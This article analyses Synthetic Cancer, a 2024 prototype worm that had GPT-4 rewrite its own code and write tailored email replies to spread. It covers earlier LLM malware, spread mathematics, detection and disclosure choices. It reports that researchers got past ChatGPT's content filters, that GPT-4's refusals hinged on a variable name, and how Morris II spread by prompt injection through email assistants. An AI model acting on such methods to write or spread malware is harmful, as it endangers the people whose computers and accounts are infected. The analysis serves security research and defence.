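# Synthetic Cancer: a 2024 prototype of a computer worm that rewrites itself with a language model

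## Self-rewriting malware before 2024

Synthetic Cancer was a prototype computer worm that used GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, to rewrite its code each time it copied itself and to write the emails that carried the copies to new victims. Zimmerman and Zollikofer (2024) presented it in the short paper *Synthetic Cancer* as "a novel type of metamorphic malware".

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write and rewrite both prose and program code, so a single model could rewrite a worm's code and write the deceptive emails that spread it. Self-rewriting malware (software written to do harm) and worms spread by deceptive email both existed long before LLMs, and several people tried using LLMs for the rewriting during 2023. How novel Synthetic Cancer was depends on exactly what they did.

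### Worms, and how defenders recognise them

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this definition and uses WannaCry as its example of a traditional worm. WannaCry got into machines through a flaw chosen in advance, and defenders can stop such a worm by repairing the flaw. A virus is similar but needs a host. It modifies other programs to include a copy of itself and runs when someone starts one of them, according to the *virus* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

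Some worms arrive by email and rely on the recipient to open them, so they need no software flaw. A 2005 NIST bulletin, carried by the Information Security News mailing list, lists these mass-mailing worms alongside those that attack network services. In *WorLLMs*, the pseudonymous programmer rain-1 (2023) recalls two famous cases: ILOVEYOU, which mailed itself to everyone in the victim's contacts, and the Anna Kournikova worm of 2001, which promised a picture of the tennis player. Such tricks are called social engineering. The definitions in NIST's *social engineering* entry mostly concern getting someone to reveal information such as a password, whereas a worm needs someone to do something, such as open an attachment.

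Antivirus programs have traditionally detected malware by its signature. *Metamorphic Malware Evolution* (Madani, 2024) describes how the scanner compares each file with a database of code snippets from known malware and flags any match. A cruder method compares hashes, which are short numbers that a fixed formula computes from a file's entire contents. Changing one character produces an unrelated hash, so the match fails. A snippet signature still matches after small edits elsewhere in the file, but not after the snippet itself is rewritten. Both methods require defenders to have already seen a very similar file.

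Other checks depend much less on how the code is written. A program that searches a mailbox and sends out copies of itself must do so however its code is written, and software that monitors running programs can detect that behaviour. A reputation check tests whether a file has already been seen on other computers, so a newly rewritten copy is more likely to fail than an old one. A digital signature, which is unrelated to a malware signature, is cryptographic data that a software publisher attaches to a file. Any change to the file invalidates the signature, and a worm cannot re-sign its copies without the publisher's secret key.

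When Zimmerman and Zollikofer packed their prototype into a single program file, Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, often flagged it. They attribute this to the file having no digital signature and a hash that Microsoft did not know. Their statement that unique copies make signature-based detection "infeasible" may well be right, but it does not cover detection on grounds like these. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, had already advised US agencies to treat antivirus software as one control among several, including whitelisting, which allows only approved programs to run, and sandboxing, which confines a program and limits what it can do.

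### Polymorphic and metamorphic code

Malware authors have two main ways of giving each copy a new appearance, and a harmless program that adds up a list of numbers is enough to show the difference. Here are two descriptions of it:

> Start with a total of zero. Go through the list from the beginning and add each number to the total. Report the total.

> If the list is empty, report zero. Otherwise set the last number aside, find the sum of the others by this same method, and add the number you set aside.

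Both give the same total for any list, such as 15 for 4, 5 and 6. But they share almost no wording, so a scanner that searches for "start with a total of zero" will find only the first. Metamorphic malware rewrites itself in this way each time it copies itself, changing its instructions but not their effect.

Polymorphic malware keeps the same instructions but encrypts them differently in each copy. Gizmodo describes such malware as able to "cryptographically shapeshift" past scanners. But the program has to decrypt itself before it can run, and a scanner can then find the unchanged instructions in the computer's memory. Metamorphic malware rewrites the instructions themselves, so no constant code remains from copy to copy.

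Writers in 2023 did not keep to this distinction. They called most of that year's experiments "polymorphic", although the code itself changed, which is closer to metamorphism.

Metamorphic malware is much older than LLMs. The older rewriting engines Madani describes work from fixed rules. They typically replace an instruction with an equivalent one, swap two steps that do not depend on each other, rename variables, insert code that does nothing, or rearrange the order in which the parts run. Because such an engine applies templates and doesn't take into account what the program is for, it could rename "total" to "sum" in the first description above but would be unlikely to arrive at the second. Madani concludes that most such engines make only limited changes, which an analyst can often detect by examining the code without running it.

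According to the same paper, though, malware authors who combine these techniques can produce variants that are "extraordinarily difficult to detect". The limit therefore seems to apply to typical engines more than to the approach itself, and a skilled author could go well beyond it. The clearest effect of an LLM is to reduce the skill required. It can write new code from a plain description of what the code should do, and Madani worries that people who could never have built a mutation engine will be able to ask for one in ordinary English.

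An LLM can get a rewrite wrong, whereas a rule that swaps two independent steps preserves the program's function by construction. Madani calls the quality of LLM-written code hit-or-miss, and lists GPT-4 as solving 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks, at the first attempt. In a self-copying program, errors accumulate because each copy is the starting point for the next. If every rewrite works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* rewrites in a row all work with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.67, five in a row succeed about 13.5% of the time. This is only an illustration, since a worm is longer than a HumanEval problem but the model also has a working version to start from. Even so, one successful rewrite is poor evidence that a worm could keep rewriting itself.

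### The experiments of 2023

Security researchers began testing ChatGPT for use in self-rewriting malware almost immediately after OpenAI released it in late 2022. In January 2023, Eran Shimony and Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk bypassed its content filters and had it write malicious code and then repeatedly produce new variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Creates Polymorphic Malware*. The complete malware, which would query ChatGPT while running on a victim's computer, was still what The Stack called a "proposed method". CyberArk researchers later announced a finished program named ChatyCaty in the HITB conference abstract *ChatGPT*.

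HYAS (2023), another security company, released BlackMamba on 7 March. BlackMamba was a keylogger, a program that records what a person types, and it got new keylogging code from OpenAI's model every time it ran. Its author, Jeff Sims, demonstrated this regeneration, but the program relied on people to spread it. Hackread's *Researcher create polymorphic Blackmamba malware with ChatGPT* mentions email and social engineering only as ways someone might pass it along.

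Hackread also repeated the claim that security products could not detect BlackMamba, but the claim drew considerable scepticism. SentinelOne replied in *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* that attackers had long hidden their traffic among respectable online services and kept malicious code in memory, and that good security software watches for malicious behaviour anyway. SentinelOne sells such software and so had an interest in saying this, but Kevin Henson, a malware analyst at IBM, also said that the ideas behind BlackMamba "are not new". The reasoning doesn't depend on either company's word, because a keylogger has to record keystrokes however its code is written.

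LLMorpher, which became public around the start of April, came closer to Synthetic Cancer. Its author, a virus hobbyist known as SPTH, mailed it to a malware researcher, who described it in Help Net Security's *Malware and machine learning*. The program searched the computer for files written in the programming language Python and copied itself into them. It stored its functions as English sentences, and OpenAI's GPT used these to write new code for every copy. SPTH called this "a new form of metamorphism", which seems fair. LLMorpher was a virus under NIST's definition because it inserted itself into other programs, and it could not spread to another computer on its own.

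Zimmerman and Zollikofer cite neither LLMorpher nor BlackMamba nor CyberArk's work. The two precursors they do cite are B42 Labs and Alex Bilzerian.

B42 Labs published its report in June 2023, and Paganini (2023) reposted it in full in *LLM meets Malware*. The group built a script that examined a Windows computer, had an LLM choose a suitable plan of attack, and then had the LLM write the code for each step, correcting errors as they came up. B42 Labs ran the script and filmed the result, so Zimmerman and Zollikofer understate the work when they call it "initial ideas". However, the report describes no self-copying or spread by email, and B42 Labs acknowledges that the model did poorly unless it was given narrow, exact tasks.

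Bilzerian's contribution, a post on the social network X, is much harder to assess because Zimmerman and Zollikofer describe it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Their introduction cites it as the example of "first prototypes for LLM-based worms", while their appendix on disclosure cites it to show that such systems "were previously suggested". Only a prototype would be a serious rival for priority, and it is unclear from their wording whether the post presented one.

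All the programs in this group whose workings are documented had the same weakness: they needed a model running on someone else's servers. Help Net Security pointed out that OpenAI could disable LLMorpher by blocking its access to GPT, and rain-1 said the same of any worm built on ChatGPT. Both added that downloadable models were already available. An open-weight model, whose parameters are public, runs without its developer's supervision, and no company can switch it off remotely. B42 Labs expected future malware to carry such models inside it.

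### How new was the combination?

People had written about the email half of the design more than they had tested it. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *LLMs and Phishing*, expected LLMs to let criminals run scams on a far larger scale, but they were writing about human scammers with better tools. WormGPT, which Unit 42 dates to July 2023, was a chatbot for criminals and did not copy itself, despite its name. Two other writers discussed self-spreading malware, though neither built anything. In April, rain-1 asked whether an LLM could be the core of a worm that works on people's feelings, for example on lonely people who grow attached to a chatbot. In November, josephtlucas (2023), in *OpenAI Preparedness Challenge*, coined "spearworming" for self-spreading malware aimed at a chosen group of people.

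"Novel" is too strong a word for either half of Synthetic Cancer taken alone. LLMorpher already had an LLM write new code for each copy of a self-copying program, which is full LLM-driven metamorphism. Zimmerman and Zollikofer don't mention it, which makes their own rewriting look newer than it was. Worms that persuade people to open an attachment go back at least to ILOVEYOU in 2000. ILOVEYOU sent everyone the same subject line, whereas an LLM can fit the message to a particular conversation. This is a real difference, but it was widely expected by 2023.

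The claim is stronger if it refers to combining LLM rewriting and LLM-written emails in one program that spreads from computer to computer. CyberArk and HYAS had code that changed but could not spread, LLMorpher copied itself but stayed on one machine, and B42 Labs had a program that could plan an attack but did not reproduce. Unless Bilzerian had more than a suggestion, nobody in this group had built the combination by the autumn of 2023. Zimmerman and Zollikofer tried it in what they describe as a weekend project.

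## What the prototype did and where it failed

### The infection cycle

Each round of copying, or generation, began when a person ran an email attachment that was a copy of the worm. The worm had GPT-4 rewrite the program's files. It then picked an existing conversation in the victim's email program, had the LLM draft a reply, and sent it with the rewritten copy attached. If the recipient ran the attachment, the cycle repeated on their computer. Zimmerman and Zollikofer describe the design at about this level and deliberately leave out technical details. The worm carried no payload. Zollikofer (2024), in *Comments on the "Synthetic Cancer – Augmenting Worms with LLMs" Paper*, notes that it had no code for extorting users or encrypting their data.

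In the paper's example, the LLM replies to a conversation about a birthday party with a message that fits the party and encourages the recipient to open the attached program. A stranger would have to explain who they are and why they attached a file, but this reply comes from a friend's real account, in a conversation the recipient remembers and may well be waiting to hear back on. The email lacks most of the usual signs of fraud, and the main one left is that the attachment is a program.

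Attackers were replying inside real email conversations before ChatGPT existed. According to US officials quoted by HealthITSecurity, attackers spreading Emotet, a family of malware that travelled by email, would steal an email chain from an infected computer and reply to it under a false identity with a malicious document attached. An LLM makes it possible to write a message for that particular conversation with no human effort.

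Human attackers have mostly not tailored their emails in this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined 180 incidents in which attackers took over an employee's email account and used it to send phishing emails (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or install malware). The attackers could have read the account's old messages for material, but only 7% of the incidents involved content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three incidents addressed recipients by name. The researchers concluded that these attackers saw more value in mailing many people than in spending time on each one. With an LLM, tailoring each email takes the attacker almost no time, so this is probably the part of the worm's design where the LLM matters most.

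Zimmerman and Zollikofer state four conditions for the attack:

- The worm has access to a capable LLM.
- The victim's email program is already logged in.
- The user is someone an email can persuade to run the attachment.
- The computer allows unsigned programs to run.

All four have to hold again on each new computer, and the last one often won't. The attachment in the birthday example is an .exe file, the standard format for Windows programs. By default, Microsoft's email program, Outlook, blocks people from sending or receiving such files, according to Microsoft's *Blocked attachments in Outlook*. Zollikofer acknowledges that two existing practices, scanning attachments for programs and requiring signatures, make the attack "quite nontrivial".

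### Two computers, and a failure rate of about half

The worm reached two computers but not a third. This shows that the two halves of the design can work together, which nobody in the 2023 group had shown. It is very little evidence about how the worm would behave over many generations.

Zimmerman and Zollikofer estimate that "approximately half" of attempts failed when GPT-4 rewrote code it had already rewritten once. They had no systematic data for this weekend project, so the figure could be far off. Even if they had logged ten such rewrites and seen five fail, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

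In comments posted on 27 February 2024, about a week after the paper's first release, Zollikofer puts the failure rate at about 50% for code rewriting in general, without restricting it to the second rewrite. If every rewrite fails half the time, two successive rewrites produce a working copy only a quarter of the time, compared with about half if first rewrites nearly always work and half of second rewrites fail. He adds that rewriting several times can lower the failure rate, but doesn't say by how much.

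Neither figure covers a third or later rewrite. Failures could become more common as small errors pile up, or less common if the surviving copies happen to be written in a way the model handles well. A longer run would have shown which happens, but the authors had a good reason not to attempt one, as the next part explains.

Research worms are also no longer limited to two computers. By June 2026, the worm built by Guan and colleagues, which attacks software flaws and doesn't rely on deceiving people, had spread through most of a simulated 33-machine network. Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026) describes that network.

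### A refusal and a lost limit

Two things happened during the rewriting that Zimmerman and Zollikofer had not expected.

The first failure was that GPT-4 sometimes refused to rewrite the code. In an earlier rewrite, GPT-4 had named a variable "WORM", and when the next request included that code, the model sometimes declined to continue. This isn't reassuring, because a variable's name has no effect on what the program does, and GPT-4 had already rewritten a program with the same function when the name was absent. The refusals therefore seem to have depended at least partly on the word. Zollikofer is more optimistic about this safeguard and says that GPT-4 can to some degree detect that it is being asked to rework malware. He expects much less from safeguards on the emails, since a request to draft a friendly reply looks the same whoever makes it.

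The other, more serious surprise was that some second-generation copies lost a safety limit during rewriting. The authors had built in this limit to restrict each copy to a single email conversation. A copy without it could have replied to many conversations at once, so the authors stopped the chain there. The worm's failure to reach a third computer was therefore partly their decision, and the test doesn't show how far it could have spread before breaking down.

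An older, rule-based engine would not normally lose a limit like this, but an LLM can drop a line that looks unimportant. A copy that loses its limit on sending email leaves more descendants than its siblings do, and a copy that can no longer send email leaves none. Over many generations, copies without the limit would come to dominate, even if GPT-4 dropped both kinds of code equally often. Because of this natural selection, a safety limit in the code of a self-rewriting program is probably a poor way to contain it. The prototype ran for too few generations to show the effect, but it did produce the kind of variation that selection needs.

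### Would more emails have meant exponential growth?

Zimmerman and Zollikofer argue that the worm would spread exponentially if each copy sent more emails. Whether it would depends on its reproduction number *R*, the average number of new infections that one infected computer causes. A simple formula is

*R* = *n* × *w* × *q*

where *n* is the number of emails an infected computer sends, *w* is the share of rewritten copies that work, and *q* is the chance that a recipient runs the copy. One infected computer leads on average to *Rᵏ* new infections in the *k*th generation. That number grows exponentially if *R* is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if *R* is below 1.

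With the safety limit in place, *n* was 1. If half the copies work, *R* is at most 0.5, and only if every recipient runs the attachment. The chain then ends after infecting at most two computers on average, counting the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). Even if rewriting always produced a working copy, *R* would equal *q*, and the chain would still end eventually unless every recipient ran the attachment.

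For larger *n*, growth requires *q* to exceed 1/(*n* × *w*):

| Emails per infected computer | *q* needed if half the copies work | *q* needed if all copies work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | growth impossible | growth impossible |
| 5 | above 40% | above 20% |
| 10 | above 20% | above 10% |
| 50 | above 4% | above 2% |

So the claim is right if the emails are numerous or persuasive enough, but sending "more" of them does not guarantee growth. If only a third of recipients run the attachment and half the copies fail, the worm eventually dies out whether each copy sends one email or five. Zimmerman and Zollikofer did not measure *q*. Zollikofer says in his comments that the social engineering "works really well", but he does not say how many people received such an email or how many fell for it.

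The right-hand column is there because the authors counted copies that ran but had lost the safety limit as failures, and those copies would still be useful to an attacker. Nobody reported how many there were, so the *w* that matters to an attacker could be anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 1, assuming the estimate of one half is roughly right.

These copies also break the assumption that *n* is 1. Suppose that 50% of copies keep the limit, 45% don't run at all, and 5% run without the limit and reply to 100 conversations each. An infected computer then sends 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 working copies on average, and *R* passes 1 once *q* is above about 18%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it was right to stop the experiment, since a small share of faulty copies could turn a chain that was certain to die out into one that grows.

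#### How often do people fall for such emails?

Some existing measurements can be compared with *q*, though none matches it closely. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling the small programs embedded in an attached document, in response to 4.14% of the emails. Two thirds of the employees saw a warning above each simulated email. Among the third who saw none, the rate was about 7.6%, calculated from the study's counts.

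At a rate of 4.14%, with half the copies working, a worm would need to send about 49 emails from each computer to keep growing, or about 27 at 7.6%. The company designed its emails to imitate broad, generic campaigns, so a reply about the recipient's birthday party should get a higher rate. But even at triple the 4.14% rate, ten emails from each computer would not be enough, because *R* would only be about 0.6.

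Real attacks from hijacked accounts give lower numbers still. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* reports that 17 of 154 hijacked accounts led to the hijacking of at least 23 more. This gives an *R* of at least 0.15, even though more than 94% of the attackers had written to over 100 people each. Among the attackers who succeeded, the median was one new account per 542 colleagues contacted, and the best was one per 26. According to the study, these figures are probably underestimates, partly because the researchers could not see victims at outside organisations and counted a new victim only if the attacker then sent phishing emails from that account too. The messages were also mostly generic. Still, a trusted sender's address was not enough by itself to produce anything like runaway growth in these attacks.

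Technical barriers also lower *q*, because recipients can't run an attachment that their email system blocks. If this happens to half of all recipients, then at ten emails per computer the worm needs 40% of the others to run the file, up from 20%.

#### The independence assumption

The argument for exponential growth also assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. This assumption is doubtful. If an infected computer rewrites the worm once and attaches that copy to ten emails, a faulty rewrite ruins all ten. The average *R* stays the same, but the worm becomes more likely to die out early.

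An *R* above 1 makes exponential growth possible, but an outbreak that starts from one computer can still easily die out. For example, if each infected computer sends ten emails, half the copies work, and recipients run the attachment 30% of the time, each infection leads to an average of 1.5 more (*R* = 1.5). The chance that the outbreak dies out is then about 37% if each email carries its own separately rewritten copy, and about 69% if all ten carry the same copy.

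One suspicious recipient can also warn the others, since people in the same email conversation usually know one another. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, employees could report a suspicious email by pressing a button. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. A company that acts on early reports can remove the remaining copies before most people have opened them. This protection would be patchy, because private groups, such as friends planning a birthday party, have no security department.

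The simple model leaves out the fact that some people have far more email contacts than others. A worm that mails everyone it can find will reach these people early and spread quickly from them. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* explains that infections can persist in such uneven networks at much lower rates of transmission than in more even ones, and gives ILOVEYOU, which infected more than 500,000 systems, as an example of an email worm that spread widely. An average *R* would therefore understate the danger from a worm that mails every contact. The effect should be weaker for a worm that sends a small, fixed number of emails from each computer, since a well-connected victim then passes on no more copies than anyone else.

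### Did rewriting defeat antivirus software?

Zimmerman and Zollikofer claim that rewriting makes signature-based detection "infeasible". That is true for hashes, but for snippet signatures it depends on how much recognisable code survives. One could test this by giving several antivirus programs a signature for one copy and counting how many later copies they still catch. Zimmerman and Zollikofer report no systematic trial of any kind.

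In the closest thing to a test, Windows Defender frequently flagged the packaged version of the worm. Defender was apparently reacting to an unsigned, unknown file, not matching it against known malware, so this does not refute the claim about signatures. A harmless program by an unknown hobbyist can set off the same alarm, so the flagging also doesn't show that Defender recognised a worm. It still counts against the worm, because Defender can block a file on a victim's computer without identifying it.

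Unique files were also nothing new for antivirus companies. In 2017, years before LLMs could be used to create them, about 96% of the malware files that Windows Defender detected and blocked appeared only once, on a single computer, according to Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017). In one case Microsoft describes, a customer downloaded a new variant of a known ransomware family, disguised as a font. Defender had no record of the file but held it as suspicious and uploaded a sample. A machine-learning classifier on Microsoft's servers gave the file a more than 95% chance of being malicious, and Defender quarantined it within about eight seconds of first contacting the servers.

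Microsoft was advertising its own product, and the 96% covers only malware that Defender caught, so it doesn't measure how much got through. Many of those files probably differed from each other less deeply than two LLM rewrites would. Even so, an antivirus program that could only recognize exact files it had seen before would already have been nearly useless in 2017.

Reputation checks make rewriting a disadvantage. SmartScreen, which runs these checks on Windows downloads, warns users about files it has no record of, and each new version of an unsigned file starts with no reputation, according to Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation*. Users can often dismiss the warning, and a message from a friend might persuade them to, but employers can remove that option.

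Later writers have sometimes repeated the claim as if someone had tested it. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey of the field, states that the worm's constant evolution "allows it to bypass signature-based detection mechanisms". This is a reasonable prediction about one detection method, but the prototype's creators never properly tested it.

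## The prize, the decision to publish and the reception

### An entry for a prize

Zimmerman, of Ohio State University, and Zollikofer, of ETH Zürich and the company Innovista Management, wrote *Synthetic Cancer* for the Swiss AI Safety Prize competition. They seem to have done much of the work in October 2023. They give 18 and 26 October as the dates they consulted online sources, and the emails in their birthday example are also dated late October.

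The paper became public about four months later. On 27 February 2024, Zollikofer wrote that they had released it "about a week ago" and had presented it at the Swiss Cyber Security Days. The conference took place in Bern on 20 and 21 February, according to BERNEXPO's *Successful premiere and looking forward to the SCSD* (2024), so the release and the presentation came at about the same time. The authors posted the paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in June and revised it on 12 July. Synthetic Cancer came out slightly before Morris II, another LLM-based worm, which made the news in March 2024, although the arXiv version of the paper appeared after that.

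The paper won first place and CHF 7,500. These details are known from the authors' own statements, which do not name the organiser, the jury, the criteria or the other entrants. The release from BERNEXPO, which hosted the conference, mentions neither the prize nor the worm. Without the criteria, first place is hard to interpret. A jury could have rewarded a vivid warning without checking how reliably the worm ran, or it could have judged the work on the technical section that the public version lacks.

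### What the authors held back

The public version omits the section on the prototype's technical design, and the authors deliberately kept other passages vague. They share the code only with researchers who study the effects of such malware and have signed an ethics statement, "or for reproduction". The wording doesn't make clear whether someone who wants to reproduce the result must also sign. The policy also doesn't explain how the authors would check that an applicant is a researcher.

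They also reported "the vulnerability" to incident databases, and give as an example MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains public catalogues of software flaws and attack techniques. Researchers who find a flaw usually report it before publishing so that the manufacturer has time to repair it. That purpose hardly applies here, because the worm relies on a person's trust and on the ordinary ability to run programs and send email, rather than on a single flaw that a manufacturer could repair. A report could still help defenders to catalogue the technique.

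Finally, the authors "strictly prohibit" any non-scientific use of their findings. This makes their intentions clear, but it won't restrain a criminal.

### Should they have published?

They published partly because others had already suggested such systems. They cite only Bilzerian's post for this, but other work also supports the claim. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* described instructions hidden in emails as worms that AI assistants could spread, and demonstrated the idea on a mock email application. LLMorpher and rain-1's essay followed within a few months. By that autumn, an attacker who followed the field could have read about both halves of Synthetic Cancer.

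This argument and the paper's claim to novelty can't both be fully true. The more the paper added to what was already public, the more it warned defenders and the more it helped attackers. The most defensible view is probably that the idea was old and the paper added some evidence that two people could build such a worm. That evidence is useful to both attackers and defenders, and redaction can't remove it.

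Their other reason for publishing is that defenders need time. Zollikofer expected the threat to need "a few months to mature" while LLMs became smaller and better at rewriting code, and he argues that the best preparation is to know what the attacker looks like. Some of the audience in Bern were already aware of the general threat. Heer (2024), in an article about the conference for the telecoms company Swisscom, calls "artificial intelligence" its most common buzzword. He lists tailored social engineering and easier disguising of malicious code among the worries, and these roughly match the two halves of the worm. The prototype could add detail about where such an attack fails.

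The main argument against publishing is that publicity can point attackers towards an approach they would not otherwise have tried. The omissions only partly address this risk. The authors describe the prototype as a weekend project, so a programmer of similar skill could probably recreate the missing section in days. The omissions do more to stop people who could not have written the worm themselves and hoped to copy it.

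Skilled attackers had little reason to want this design, since they could already reach thousands of people with ordinary phishing. About half of the worm's second rewrites failed, and common security settings block the kind of file it sent. Publishing a redacted paper was therefore probably reasonable, more because the worm was weak than because of the redactions. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the failure rate, or the claim that the emails work well, without the authors' help.

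Zollikofer also says the prototype itself was not dangerous, because it only demonstrated copying and spreading and carried no payload. But he and Zimmerman had called it "very dangerous" when some copies lost their one-conversation limit, and they stopped the test for that reason. A worm without a payload can still do damage, as the Morris worm did in 1988 when it disabled many computers by running too many copies of itself.

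Guan and colleagues followed a fuller policy for their 2026 worm study. Before releasing it, they sought guidance from their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They ran the worm only inside an isolated virtual network and did not improve its ability to hide beyond what the experiment required. They are working with the university on a process for vetting researchers who want the code, and they plan to release the test environment openly so that others can study defences without first obtaining the worm. Synthetic Cancer could not have taken all these precautions, since evading detection was half of what it set out to demonstrate. It was also a much smaller project with a much less capable worm. Even so, a public test environment would have been useful, and having an outside body vet requests for the code would have been better than relying on an ethics statement alone.

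### The proposed defences

Zimmerman and Zollikofer's main proposal is for security software to detect when a program contacts an LLM over the internet or runs one on the computer itself. They concede that this is "non-trivial", because ordinary software, such as text completion on Apple's computers, also uses language models.

An alarm that goes off at any LLM use will produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 4,000 of a company's 10,000 computers use an LLM for ordinary work on a given day, and a worm has infected 10 others. The alarm will produce 4,010 alerts, of which about one in 400 is real, and nobody will investigate them all. These numbers are invented, but the share of real alerts falls as more people use LLMs at work.

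A narrower rule would work better, because few legitimate programs are unknown to the security software and also contact an LLM, search the mailbox and then send out program files within a short time. But contacting the LLM is then only one clue among several, and the others would be suspicious without it.

Detecting a model that runs locally is easier in one respect. "Synthetic Cancer" notes that LLMs are too large to attach to an email, so a worm that uses its own model has to download it after infecting the computer, and security software could look for an unfamiliar program that fetches a very large file. Zollikofer suggests that this clue might disappear if every computer came with a built-in LLM for its user's personal assistant, because malware might be able to use that one.

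The two existing defences that Zollikofer mentions, signature requirements and attachment scanning, look more promising. Neither depends on recognising the worm or knowing that an LLM wrote it, so the worm can't evade them by rewriting itself. But while a company can enforce such rules on its own machines, many home users can run whatever they like, and attachment scanning misses files that arrive by another route.

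Zimmerman and Zollikofer expect less from the companies that provide the models. A request to rewrite a worm can look like an ordinary request to tidy up code, and GPT-4 refused inconsistently. OpenAI could probably also have disabled the prototype by closing the account it used, as it could have done with LLMorpher. Neither measure works against a worm that runs an open-weight model, and Guan and colleagues call such central controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm.

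#### Does training help?

The paper and Zollikofer's comments seem inconsistent on the value of training people to recognise deceptive emails. The paper expresses doubt that more awareness of social engineering "will solve this", since an LLM writes the replies. Zollikofer recommends that companies train their staff on these attacks.

Both can be right, because a measure can help without solving the problem. Training lowers *q*, the chance that a recipient runs the attachment. In the earlier example of ten emails per computer, where *q* was 30% and *R* was 1.5, halving *q* would reduce *R* to 0.75. The outbreak would then die out even though people would still fall for some of the emails.

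It is unclear whether training can halve *q*. Lain and colleagues found that a common form of training, showing employees a training page after they fall for a simulated phishing email, did not make them more resistant and may have made them less so. The content of the training probably matters too. Advice to look for clumsy language or unknown senders doesn't help against a fluent reply from a friend's account. A rule never to run a program that arrives by email would have protected the recipient in the birthday example, because it doesn't depend on how the message reads.

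### Press coverage and later scholarship

Zollikofer mentions questions from journalists at the conference in February, and New Scientist covered the prototype in July 2024.

A reader who stops before the paper's appendix could easily mistake the design for the result and think the worm was a working threat, whereas Zollikofer described a threat that still had to mature. The abstract presents a "functional minimal prototype", and the main text describes in the present tense a worm that rewrites itself, evades detection and closes the "infectious circle". The failed rewrites, the lost safety limit and the two-computer maximum are all in the appendix.

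Some researchers continued to treat LLM-rewritten malware as something still to come. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) lists it among the things its authors "foresee", over a year after the presentation in Bern. By then, the prototypes LLMorpher and Synthetic Cancer had already done such rewriting.

Morris II, the other LLM-based worm of early 2024, is the closest comparison, but it targeted AI assistants instead of people. Davies (2024), in *This AI malware worm can steal private data and send spam emails*, describes how researchers in the United States and Israel built an email system that used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to answer messages. They then sent it text that made the model repeat the same text in its reply and carry out a harmful task, such as giving away personal data, without anyone opening a file. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent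 Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack still requires an assistant that automatically stores incoming messages, retrieves them later and acts on them. The same analysis reports a test with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, in which one configuration compromised a new assistant with about one in five generated messages. At that rate, an infected assistant would need to send more than five messages to cause more than one new infection on average, and all the recipients would need a similarly vulnerable assistant. Signed programs, attachment scanning for program files and staff training would do little against Morris II, because it involves no program file and no human decision. However, it cannot spread through people who read and answer their own email, which is how Synthetic Cancer was designed to spread.

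Writers sometimes overlook this difference. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites Morris II as evidence that social engineering by email can now run in a "fully autonomous, LLM-driven loop". That phrase better describes what Synthetic Cancer attempted, because Morris II does not deceive people.

In their introduction, Guan and colleagues likewise cite the work on self-replicating prompts as a precursor but do not mention Synthetic Cancer. They present their worm as the first to combine LLM-generated reasoning, self-copying, and computing power taken from the machines it infects. Synthetic Cancer doesn't contradict that claim, because its method of attack was fixed in advance and its LLM ran on OpenAI's servers.

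## What later evidence shows about AI's help to attackers

In February 2024, Zollikofer expected the threat to need "a few months to mature". By December 2026 there was much more evidence, but most of it concerned only a single part of the worm's design, and very little compared attackers who use AI with attackers who don't.

### Uplift needs a comparison

Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it similarly, as the extra harm that attackers cause with AI, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. As a formula:

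uplift = (result with AI) − (result without AI)

If a gang that uses AI breaks into 12 companies in a month and would have broken into 10 without it, the uplift from AI is the 2 extra companies.

Synthetic Cancer shows only what Zimmerman and Zollikofer achieved with a language model. They built a worm with GPT-4 in a weekend, and it reached two computers. They might have done the same that weekend with an old rule-based rewriting engine and one stock email for every recipient, but nobody knows. They didn't need a comparison group to show that such a worm was possible, but without one, their result is compatible with a large uplift from AI, a small one or none.

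Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill and on what the attacker would otherwise use. Someone who cannot program gains a lot from a model that can, while SPTH, who built LLMorpher, would presumably gain less. Once capable open-weight models are free to download, a commercial model adds only what it can do beyond them, even if AI as a whole helps attackers a great deal.

### Rewriting works better with a test at the end

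*LLMalMorph* (2025) gives much better measurements of rewriting than the prototype did. The researchers had an open-source LLM rewrite the source code of 10 Windows malware programs one function (a self-contained block of code) at a time, in six styles. They submitted the resulting 618 variants to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs.

Detection rates fell by 31% for variants of one simple malware program and by 10–15% for variants of three more complex ones. If 80 out of 100 antivirus programs recognised an original, a 10–15% fall would leave about 70 that still recognised the variant. Roughly 27% of the variants were no better at evading detection than the malware they came from. According to the same paper, these antivirus programs rely mainly on signatures and on examining files without running them, the methods against which rewriting should help most. The 2024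 claim that rewriting makes signature-based detection "infeasible" therefore looks too strong, although a worm that rewrote all of its code might do better than variants in which only some functions had changed.

The study's most striking figure is a success rate of up to 91% against a single machine-learning detector. This is the best result for one style of rewriting on particular programs, not an average.

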